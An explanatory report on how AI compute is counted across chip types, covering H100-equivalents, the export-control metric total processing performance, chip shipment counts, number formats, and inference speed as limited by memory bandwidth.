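# Measuring AI compute across chip types: common units, chip counts and market shares

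## AI chips, number formats and what there is to count

AI compute is the computing power available for training and running AI systems. It comes mostly from AI chips, which are data-centre processors that companies build mainly for AI work and either sell or keep for themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a public database of chip sales, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of these chips by late 2025. The figure has to be estimated because most sellers do not disclose how many chips they ship. It is also hard to interpret because the fastest chips on the market are more than thirty times as fast as the slowest. Measuring the world's AI compute therefore requires estimating how many chips of each type exist and converting them all into one unit.

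### What an AI chip does

*AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, defines AI chips as chips that are fast and efficient at AI calculations at the expense of other calculations. The main AI calculation is matrix multiplication. A neural network stores what it has learned as large grids of numbers, called weights, and processes an input by multiplying it by one grid after another and adding up the products. Older graphics chips did these sums one element, or one short row, at a time. Modern AI chips have special units for matrix multiplication, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. According to Nvidia's technical description of the B300 chip, a tensor core multiplies and adds whole small matrices in a single instruction.

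An operation is one multiplication or one addition, and a chip's speed is the number of operations it can do per second (FLOP/s for floating-point numbers). Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each produces n² entries, and each entry takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the total is about 2n³ operations, or 137 billion for matrices with 4,096 rows. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, the multiplication would take about 70 microseconds.

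That speed is a peak that chips do not reach in real work. In a study of hardware up to 2023, Epoch AI estimated that chips usually run at 20% to 70% of their specified speed in AI training. Peak speed is still the usual basis for comparison, mainly because manufacturers publish it for most chips.

### Number formats and dense operations

A number format is the way a chip stores a number, and its bit width is how many bits (zeros and ones) each number takes up. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256 and four bits 16. AI developers have found ways to make their models work with less precision, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Format names combine the type with the width. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, INT8 is an 8-bit integer format, and BF16 is a 16-bit floating-point format that Google developed.

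Narrower formats are faster because their circuits are smaller, so more fit on the same area of chip, and because each number takes up less memory. As a rule, halving the bit width doubles the peak speed. The H100 and the B200 follow this rule exactly, but two newer Nvidia chips do not.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
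| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 1,979 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 192 GiB | 7.4 TB/s |

The speeds are in trillions of dense floating-point operations per second and come from Nvidia's and Google's published specifications. The B200 and B300 speeds are for chips in Nvidia's large racks, where they are rated about 10% faster than on their own.

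The speed of Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, far more than doubles between 16 and 8 bits, so its lead over the B300 depends on the format. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the B300 at 16 bits, 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits and 2.3 times as fast at 4 bits. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 8 bits but 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, the specification page for the TPU v7, lists the same peak speed in FP8 as in BF16 for the two earlier Google chips in its comparison.

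A chip's rated speed can differ even between two formats of the same width. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 B300s at 720 quadrillion operations per second in FP8 but 24 quadrillion in INT8, a thirtieth as much. Using the INT8 figure for the B300 would make it look slower than chips several years older.

Recent Nvidia chips can skip part of the work when two of every four neighbouring values are zero, which doubles their theoretical speed in most formats. Speeds that assume this shortcut are called sparse, and speeds that don't are called dense. Few models have zeros in this pattern. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but this figure assumes sparsity and is half as high without it, according to a footnote in the chip's datasheet. Google's figure for the TPU v7 is 4,614 trillion, which is 17% higher than the H100's sparse speed and 2.3 times its dense speed.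 Nvidia's specifications for Rubin list both kinds in adjacent rows. According to the footnotes, the 4-bit speed for running models (50 quadrillion operations per second) is sparse and the 4-bit speed for training them (35 quadrillion) is dense.

### Memory capacity and memory bandwidth

A chip's processor can only calculate with data that has reached it. Memory capacity is how much data fits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory mounted beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is how much data can move from that memory to the processor each second.

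Memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. At 8-bit precision, the H100 must do about 590 operations with each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy (its peak speed divided by its bandwidth). When a large language model writes an answer for a single user, each 8-bit weight is used in only two operations, one multiplication and one addition, before the chip needs the next weight. The H100 would then run at about 0.3% of its peak speed. Operators can use each fetched weight in more operations by serving many users at once, but they then need more memory to hold all the conversations.

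Epoch AI found that across 47 AI chips in use between 2010 and 2023, computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only about every four. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. The gap also means that a measure based on speed alone treats some rather different chips as identical. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same rate as the H100, but it has 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth.

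### The chip families

Some AI chips are merchant chips, which their designer sells to many buyers. Others are custom chips, which a company designs mainly for its own data centres. Most of the facts below about who designs, makes and uses each chip family come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its sales estimates.

Nvidia, the largest merchant seller of AI chips, calls its chips GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips. Its Hopper generation began with the H100 in late 2022 and includes the H200 and the H20, a heavily downgraded version for China. Blackwell followed with the B200 in late 2024 and the B300 in mid-2025, mostly in racks of 72 called NVL72. The next generation is Rubin, and Nvidia now says its Rubin racks are in full production.

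AMD's Instinct chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's on the open market. The MI300X, launched in December 2023, competed with the H100, and the MI350 series, launched in June 2025, competes with Blackwell.

Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is the largest family of custom AI chips. Google designs the architecture, and the chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips. Google has usually had a cheaper chip (v5e, v6e) and a larger one for training (v5p, v7) in production at the same time. Google and Broadcom have decided to sell TPUs directly to outside companies such as Anthropic, so the distinction between custom and merchant chips is becoming less clear for TPUs.

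Amazon designs Trainium through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought. Trainium2 arrived in late 2024 and has about two-thirds of the H100's speed. Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. Anthropic, which rents the chips, is the main user.

Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C are the leading Chinese designs. Their published specifications vary, with figures for the 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the subvariant.

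Cambricon, a Beijing company spun out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a smaller rival to Huawei. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes Cambricon's Siyuan 590, which has about a quarter of the H100's 8-bit speed.

Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups also have AI chips. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its totals and believes they make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute, though it describes its research on most of them as limited and shallow.

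### Why a count of chips is not enough

A Trainium2, a TPU v7 and a B300 each count as one chip, but the B300 can perform nearly four times as many 8-bit operations per second as the Trainium2. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Unit counts can also understate growth in compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in units between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their compute doubled because production had moved to more powerful models.

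So the count has to go type by type, with a weight for each:

Total compute = Σ (number of chips of type *i* × conversion factor of type *i*)

The conversion factor is the amount of compute in one chip of a given type, usually expressed in H100-equivalents (H100e). A million each of Trainium2, TPU v7 and B300 come to about 0.7 + 2.3 + 2.5 = 5.5 million H100e. A percentage error in either the chip count or the conversion factor causes the same percentage error in the total for that chip type. For Nvidia, the factor is on the datasheet and nearly all the difficulty is in counting the chips, whereas for Huawei both numbers are uncertain.

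The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on what one chip is, but Nvidia has made this unclear. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs and expected to sell 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026 (CRN, *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025*, 2025). Each Blackwell package joins two dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Epoch AI points to small print on Huang's slide, "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip", and concludes that he was counting dies, which means the six million GPUs were three million packages.

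Nvidia's engineers instead treat a Blackwell GPU's two dies as a single processor in their specifications, and all the published speeds are per package. Multiplying Huang's six million by the datasheet speed would therefore overstate the total by about 7.5 million H100e. For scale, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at just over 15 million H100e in January 2026.

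Nvidia's rack names have changed too. Lockwood, who keeps public technical notes on supercomputing hardware, records that Nvidia said in 2025 it would count dies from Rubin onwards and call the new rack NVL144, then went back to NVL72 in January 2026. The rack holds 72 packages under either name. It also holds 36 "superchips", Nvidia's term for two GPUs and a central processor on one board, so a reader could count 36, 72 or 144 chips. Google's TPU v7 also has two chiplets, but Google counts it as one chip.

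### Stock, flow, revenue, ownership and use

Even when the chips are well defined, "how much compute" can mean several things. The stock is all the compute that exists on a given date. The flow is what sellers add in a period, such as the chips they deliver in a quarter. Revenue is the money sellers receive, which depends on prices as well as quantities. Compute owned is the capacity of the chips a company owns, and compute used is the capacity it runs its work on, whether owned or rented. Anthropic uses many Trainium2 chips that Amazon owns, so those chips would be listed under Amazon in a table of owners and under Anthropic in a table of users.

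Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds a chip to the stock when it is delivered and ready for installation, which can be some time before it is switched on. The estimates do not subtract retired chips.

The right quantity to count depends on its intended use. Forecasters of AI progress need both the stock, which limits how much AI training and use is possible at once, and the flow, which shows how fast that limit is rising. Epoch AI compiles its totals for this purpose and says they are not intended for industry or financial analysis.

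Export-control officials partly assess chips individually. US rules set a threshold for a single chip's total processing performance, which combines speed with bit width. The H100 and H200 exceed it almost tenfold, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. IFP also explains that before approving a sale to China, the licensing agencies must judge whether it would take chips away from American customers. To do that, they need to know how many chips are supplied over a given period and roughly where they go.

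Huang's forecast of 20 million GPUs came with a figure of $500 billion in cumulative sales, and in March 2026 he raised the estimate to at least $1 trillion through 2027. The $500 billion works out to $25,000 per GPU as Huang counts them, or $50,000 per package. The sales total gives investors the revenue figure they want, but forecasters can do little with it until someone works out which chips the money bought and at what price, because a dollar buys very different amounts of compute from different sellers.

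## Converting chips by their published speed: H100-equivalents and total processing performance

A chip's conversion factor is easiest to get from the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Researchers mostly use H100-equivalents (H100e), which express that speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. US export officials use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the chip's peak speed by the bit width of the numbers it works on.

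### H100-equivalents

The conversion factor for H100e takes a single division:

Conversion factor = peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

A chip's factor in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its peak speed divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPU v7 has a peak of 4,614 trillion, so its factor is 4,614 ÷ 1,979 = 2.33, and 100,000 of them equal 233,000 H100e. Epoch AI uses H100e for its chip sales data, rather than total operations per second, because a reference chip is much easier to picture.

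A chip's 8-bit speed can be for FP8 or INT8, and on some chips the two differ widely. Google lists the TPU v6e at 1,836 trillion operations per second in INT8 but only 918 trillion in FP8, which makes it either 0.93 or 0.46 H100-equivalents. On Nvidia's B300, INT8 is slower than FP8. Epoch AI uses a chip's highest rating at 8 bits or more, so it counts the TPU v6e as 0.93. For older chips that have no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion data set on who owns the chips, uses the 16-bit speed.

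### Total processing performance

TPP comes from the US Commerce Control List, whose entry 3A090 determines which AI chips need a licence for export to China and other restricted destinations. The entry defines TPP as "2 x 'MacTOPS' x 'bit length of the operation'", added up over all the processing units on the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, printed the entry in full in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

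MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on computing power and AI, points out that some writers instead count a multiply-accumulate as one operation, which halves the result.

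In practice, an exporter works out a chip's TPP in three steps:

1. Find the chip's peak dense speed in each number format, in trillions of operations per second, using the highest figures the manufacturer claims.
2. Multiply each speed by the bit width of the format.
3. Keep the largest product.

For the H100, 989.5 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to 15,832, which is its TPP.

The entry covers a chip if it meets any of these four tests:

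| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 escapes all four if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, counting only dies made with non-planar transistors (all leading-edge dies are). The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4. Without a density test, a designer could split a fast chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and the buyer could wire them together.

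Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below these limits. Its die is the same size, but its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit. The US government therefore had to restrict it separately in April 2025.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the export threshold. IFP must mean paragraph a's threshold for dense chips, 1,600, because the chips' total processing performance of 15,832 is 9.9 times that number but only 3.3 times the paragraph's other threshold, 4,800.

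### Conversion factors for twelve chips

The table applies both formulas to the main AI chips. Speeds are dense and in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | H100e | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | – | 0.32 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 1,979 | – | 1.00 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 1,979 | – | 1.00 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | – | 0.15 | 2,368 |
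| Nvidia B200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.53 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.53 | 60,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 2,615 | – | 1.32 | 20,919 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 | – | 0.93 | 14,688 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 2.33 | 36,912 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | – | 0.66 | 10,672 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 560–800 | – | 0.28–0.40 | 4,480–6,400 |
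| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780–800 | 1,560–1,600 | – | 0.79–0.81 | 12,480–12,800 |

Most of the speeds come from the manufacturers' specifications. The Huawei ranges come from Epoch AI, and the H20's speeds follow from its reported TPP. A dash means the maker lists no 4-bit floating-point speed. The TPP column gives the largest product of speed and bit length among the formats shown.

The B200 and B300 rows again use the speeds of chips in large racks. On its own, a B200 has an 8-bit speed of 4,500 trillion operations per second, which gives a factor of 2.27 and a TPP of 36,000. An analyst who doesn't know how a buyer has installed its B200s can therefore misestimate their computing power by about 10% from the conversion alone.

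Readers of Nvidia's own pages can easily make a larger error. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) lists FP8 speeds of 72 and 36 quadrillion operations per second for a server with eight B200s. The lower speed is the dense one. Nvidia's web page for the HGX B200, which also has eight B200s, lists only the higher speed. Anyone who mistook it for the dense speed would count each chip as 4.5 H100e, twice the correct number.

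### Where the two units agree and where they part

H100e and TPP usually rank chips identically because speed usually scales inversely with bit width. Suppose a chip does *s* trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 2*s* at 8 bits and 4*s* at 4 bits. Its TPP is then 16*s* whichever format the exporter uses, and its H100e factor is 2*s* ÷ 1,979. Dividing one by the other gives 15,832 for every such chip, so:

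H100e factor = TPP ÷ 15,832

This holds for nearly every row of the table. The A100's TPP of 4,992 gives 0.32 and the TPU v7's 36,912 gives 2.33, the same as their 8-bit factors. Trainium2's TPP gives 0.67, compared with an 8-bit factor of 0.66, because its 8-bit speed is a little less than double its 16-bit speed.

The B300 is an exception to this rule because it is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. TPP uses the largest product of speed and bit length, which for the B300 is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. Dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 3.8 H100e, compared with 2.5 by 8-bit speed. The B300 therefore rates 50% higher than the B200 by TPP, although the two chips are equal by 8-bit speed.

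The B300's gain over the B200 also doesn't show up in sparse speeds. According to Nvidia's specifications for the DGX B300, eight of the chips reach 144 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity and 108 quadrillion without. Eight B200s also reach 144 quadrillion with sparsity, but only 72 quadrillion without. The usual shortcut of halving the sparse speed to get the speed without sparsity is therefore accurate for the B200 but gives a result a third too low for the B300.

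Rubin departs from the rule between 16 and 8 bits, since Nvidia rates it more than four times as fast at 8 bits. H100e and TPP differ most for the B300, but both give 8.8 H100e for Rubin because its speed multiplied by bit length is 140,000 at both 8 and 4 bits. Rubin would count as 4.0 H100e in a unit based on 16-bit speed, so the choice between 8 and 16 bits matters most for this chip.

### Why Epoch AI moved from 16 bits to 8

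*Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), Epoch AI's October 2024 estimate of who owned the world's GPUs and TPUs, converted chips to H100e by their 16-bit speed, with the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's current data use 8-bit speed instead. Epoch AI says it uses this measure because AI companies now widely run models in 8-bit formats, and the major labs also use them for training.

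There was little public evidence for the claim about training when Epoch AI last surveyed it. *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used a language model to search the technical reports and code of 837 notable AI models released since 2008, and identified the training format of 272. The 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models by about their third year and became the default within five. FP8 training was only emerging in May 2025, and would become standard by about 2028 if it followed the same pattern.

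That record probably lags behind practice at the largest labs, though. The study found that early adopters of a format tend to develop the most compute-intensive models, and many of those developers no longer publish training details. A unit for the world's compute should reflect how most of that compute is used, so 8 bits seems the better choice for 2025 and 2026, even if most published models still use 16.

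By published speed, an A100 is worth 0.32 of an H100 at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision, because the A100 also doubles its speed in INT8. But the A100 has no FP8 mode, and FP8 is the 8-bit format that developers mainly train in. A developer who trains in FP8 on H100s has to use 16 bits on A100s. The speeds are then 1,979 trillion and 312 trillion operations per second, so an A100 is worth only 0.16 of an H100. Nvidia makes the same comparison when it advertises the H100's tensor cores as up to six times as fast as the A100's. The standard factor could therefore overstate the compute of A100s by a factor of two for this kind of work.

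Switching from a 16-bit to an 8-bit H100e halves the weight of chips that run no faster at 8 bits, because the H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Google rates its TPU v4 at 275 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits, so it counts as 0.28 H100e in the 16-bit unit and 0.14 in the 8-bit one. Its TPP, 275 × 16 = 4,400, is also 0.28 times the H100's. The switch to 8 bits therefore makes an old fleet look smaller and growth since then look faster.

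Figures from different years can also use different units under the same name. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² operations per second at 16 bits. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 20 million H100e, while dividing by the more familiar 1,979 trillion operations per second gives only 10 million.

The next change may be to 4 bits, which is a problem for H100e because the H100 has no 4-bit mode. One solution is to compare each chip in the fastest format it supports. A B300 would then count as 15,000 ÷ 1,979 = 7.6 H100e, three times its present factor. IFP estimated the US lead over China in AI compute produced in 2026 both ways. If the US sold China no AI chips and there was no smuggling, the US would have 21 times as much compute as China with Blackwell chips counted at 8 bits, and 49 times as much with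 them counted at 4 bits.

IFP still compares chips mainly by their 8-bit speed. In December 2025 it knew of no leading company that trained large models in a way that benefits from Blackwell's 4-bit speed. It also notes that Hopper chips such as the H100 can store a model's weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which gives them part of the benefit of 4-bit formats when running models. Counting Blackwell chips at their 4-bit speed would therefore exaggerate their lead over Hopper in practice. This argument will weaken if developers start calculating in 4 bits on a large scale.

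### When the specifications themselves are in dispute

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon publish speeds for their chips, so anyone can check the factors above. For Chinese chips, analysts often have to choose between conflicting reports.

Cambricon's Siyuan 590 shows how much can depend on that choice. Epoch AI collected three figures for it. A news article gives 512 trillion INT8 operations per second. A slide attributed to Cambricon's co-founder Chen Yunji, which survives as a photo on a Chinese news site, gives 345 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Press coverage of a report by the brokerage Bernstein puts the chip's TPP at 4,493.

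| Reported figure | H100e factor | Implied TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 512 trillion at 8 bits | 0.26 | 4,096 |
| TPP of 4,493 | 0.28 | 4,493 |
| 345 trillion at 16 bits | 0.35 | 5,520 |

The highest factor is 35% above the lowest, so any estimate of Cambricon's total compute can vary by that much depending on the factor used, however well its unit sales are known. The figures also fall on both sides of the 4,800 threshold in the export rules.

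Both speeds could be correct if the chip gains less than usual from 8-bit numbers (512 is only 1.5 times 345), but the highest-value rule would then give a TPP of 5,520, not 4,493. Epoch AI uses 0.26 H100-equivalents as its central estimate, which it treats as uncertain. It cites reports that the chip has about 80% of the A100's performance, which fits the INT8 figure of 512 trillion operations per second (82% of the A100's speed). The 16-bit figure would make the Siyuan 590 about 11% faster than an A100.

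Huawei's Ascend 910B has a similar spread, in this case because its speed depends on the subvariant. The most common 16-bit figure, 320 trillion operations per second, gives a factor of 0.32 and a TPP of 5,120. Epoch AI repeatedly draws speeds at random from the whole range so that its totals reflect the uncertainty.

For the newer 910C, the reports nearly agree on a 16-bit speed of 780 to 800 trillion operations per second. IFP's statement that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than the 910C implies around 750 trillion. The 8-bit speed is less certain because Huawei has not published it. Epoch AI assumes that it is double the 16-bit speed, as on most chips. If the 910C ran no faster with 8-bit numbers, it would count as 0.4 H100s instead of 0.8, and the error would apply to every 910C in the count.

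### Adding up TPP across many chips

Entry 3A090 applies TPP to one chip at a time. The US government has also used TPP to limit the total compute that countries and companies could receive.

The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025. It left close allies largely unrestricted and gave most other countries a quota. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the default quota was 790 million TPP per country and could be raised by up to 100%. Another law firm, Perkins Coie, equates that default to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. Dividing 790 million by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives a similar figure, about 49,900 H100s.

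The number of chips a TPP quota allows depends on the model. The quota would have covered about 13,200 B300s, whose combined 8-bit speed equals that of 33,300 H100s. A country that bought B300s and ran them at 8 bits would have had a third less compute than one that used the same quota for H100s. This is because TPP is calculated from the format that gives the highest TPP for each chip, so the B300's 4-bit speed counts against the quota whether or not the buyer uses it.

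Companies could also apply for quotas of their own. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* puts the limit for a company with "national" authorisation at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027. A company with the broader "universal" authorisation, open only to those based in allied countries, had to keep less than 7% of its total AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group. To comply, it would have needed a running total of its compute in TPP across every type of controlled chip it owned.

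TPP totals are so large that they are easy to misstate. *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, reproduces the official schedule, in which a company's cumulative quota per country rises to 5,064,000,000 TPP in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. Its text gives the total as around 5 million TPP, which would be about 320 H100s.

Even the official country totals would not have measured a country's compute. Chips that went to companies with either authorisation did not count against the host country's quota, as BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per customer per year, did not count either.

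In May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply with the quotas, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as defunct.

BIS still used TPP when it changed its policy on chip exports to China on January 15, 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials previously presumed they would deny applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, but now decide case by case. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has the same arithmetic speed as the MI300X in the table, so its TPP is less than half a percent below the limit. The B200 exceeds both limits.

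The highest-value rule could decide whether a future chip falls within the 21,000 limit. A chip with half the B300's speed would have a TPP of 20,000 at 8 bits, within the limit, but its 4-bit speed would raise its TPP to 30,000. Press reports in 2025 said the B30A, a chip Nvidia proposed for the Chinese market, would have roughly half the B300's speed.

The bandwidth limit supplements TPP, which doesn't measure bandwidth. The H100 and H200 have identical TPPs even though their bandwidths differ. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by an AI policy institute, explains that higher bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently.

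The 2026 rule also requires an applicant to show that the total TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP of its shipments to US customers for use in the United States. Both totals run from the product's first US commercial shipments to the date of the application. If every unit has the same TPP, the limit is one chip exported for every two shipped for use in the US. A seller that had shipped two million H200s to American data centres could therefore apply to export up to one million.

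An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of each shipment to confirm that the chips' TPP and bandwidth match the figures in the application. Under entry 3A090 by itself, TPP is calculated from the highest speed the manufacturer claims.

### The case for a paper unit, and its limit

Published speeds have some practical advantages as a basis for counting. Anyone can look them up and get the same conversion factor, whereas a measured speed depends on who ran the test and how. They are available for chips that nobody outside the manufacturer has tested, and even the Chinese chips have reported figures, though these are open to dispute. They also don't change over time. The H100's rated speed is the same as when it was new, although better software has made it faster in use. Export officials need this kind of number because an exporter has to know whether a chip requires a licence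 before shipping it.

Epoch AI also argues that operations per second is the single most useful measure of AI chips, though an imperfect one, because the chips exist to perform operations.

Units based on published chip speeds can change even when the speeds do not. In 2006, following an international agreement, BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced a measure in millions of theoretical operations per second with one in "weighted teraflops". In October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* replaced the year-old first version of 3A090 with the current paragraphs a and b.

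The main limitation of units based on published peak speed is that chips run below their peak in practice, by a proportion that varies with the chip and the task. If every chip ran at 40% of its peak, the ratios between them would be unchanged and the shortfall would not affect conversion.

*Transformative AI and Compute* attributes the shortfall to three things that specification sheets leave out: the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from each other, work that does not divide neatly between processors, and software that does not make full use of the hardware. In practice, ten chips that each do 10 trillion operations per second do fewer than 100 trillion together. The shortfall is larger for chips with weak networks or immature software. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters, and concludes that Huawei is further behind Nvidia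 in practice than the specifications suggest. A factor of 0.8 for the 910C is therefore probably too high.

The paper factor understates the H20's capacity for running models. The H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, but its memory bandwidth is 4 TB per second, compared with the H100's 3.35. When a chip generates answers for a few users at a time, memory bandwidth limits its speed, so an H20 can match or beat an H100. A million H20s are equivalent to 150,000 H100e for training, but could be equivalent to several times that for running models.

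Published speeds can be misleading even for comparing two number formats on the same chip. In *Low precision training*, Lockwood describes tests of FP8 training on the H100, whose published FP8 speed is twice its 16-bit speed. None of the methods tested came close to doubling the speed. The method DeepSeek used to train its V3 model gained the least, because the H100 has no circuits for the fine-grained rescaling that keeps 8-bit numbers accurate and must do it in software during each matrix multiplication. Blackwell chips such as the B200 do this rescaling in hardware, so in FP8 training a B200 may be worth more than the 2.5 H100s implied by its datasheet.

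## Converting chips by measured work: benchmarks and inference indices

No single conversion factor can accurately represent a chip such as the H20, because running a language model (inference) involves two kinds of work that depend on different parts of the chip. Researchers can get a better factor by calculating how fast each chip should do a particular job from its memory specifications and peak speed, or by timing real chips doing the job. For the newest chips and largest models, both methods can give factors at least ten times those based on peak speed alone.

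### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model can process all of a prompt's tokens together, so the chip does thousands of operations with each weight it fetches, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast the prompt is processed. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The chip has to fetch the weights again for every token, so memory bandwidth is often the limit instead.

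Engineers call the number of operations per byte moved a job's arithmetic intensity. It decides whether the processor or the memory is the limit, as SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary*, from a research firm that covers the chip industry, explains. A simple rule gives the shortest possible time for a job:

Time = max(operations ÷ peak speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The chip can calculate and fetch data simultaneously, so only the slower of the two matters.

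A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each occupies 70 GB. Generating one token takes two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations. An H100 could do the arithmetic in 0.07 milliseconds, but it needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights from memory at 3.35 TB per second. It can therefore generate at most 48 tokens a second for one user. The H200 also counts as 1 H100e, but its limit is 69 tokens a second because it has a bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second (SemiAnalysis, *AI Chips for LLM Inference*).

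Reading a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 1,400 trillion operations. The H100 and the H200 both need 0.71 seconds for the arithmetic and about 0.02 seconds or less to fetch the weights once, so the H200's extra bandwidth makes no difference.

| Chip | H100e | Reading a 10,000-token prompt | Writing for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 0.71 s | 48 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 0.71 s | 69 tokens/s |
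| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.7 s | 57 tokens/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 114 tokens/s |

The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to read the prompt, then writes the answer 19% faster.

The comparison also changes with the number of users, because each additional user adds arithmetic but doesn't require the chip to fetch the weights again. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit of 2,100 tokens a second in total at about 37 users, while the H100 reaches its limit of 14,100 at about 295. An H20 is therefore worth 1.2 H100s with one user, 0.44 with 100 users and 0.15 with 300.

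### Room for conversations

This calculation leaves out the memory that conversations take up. A chip stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The 70 GB model leaves 10 GB of an H100's memory for these caches and 71 GB of an H200's. The H200 can therefore hold about seven times as many conversations of the same length, even though its memory is only 76% larger.

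AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks in many steps, need especially large caches. In coding and office tasks that NVIDIA (2026) describes, the median conversation grew from about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th. If the cache doesn't fit, the chip has to process earlier text again.

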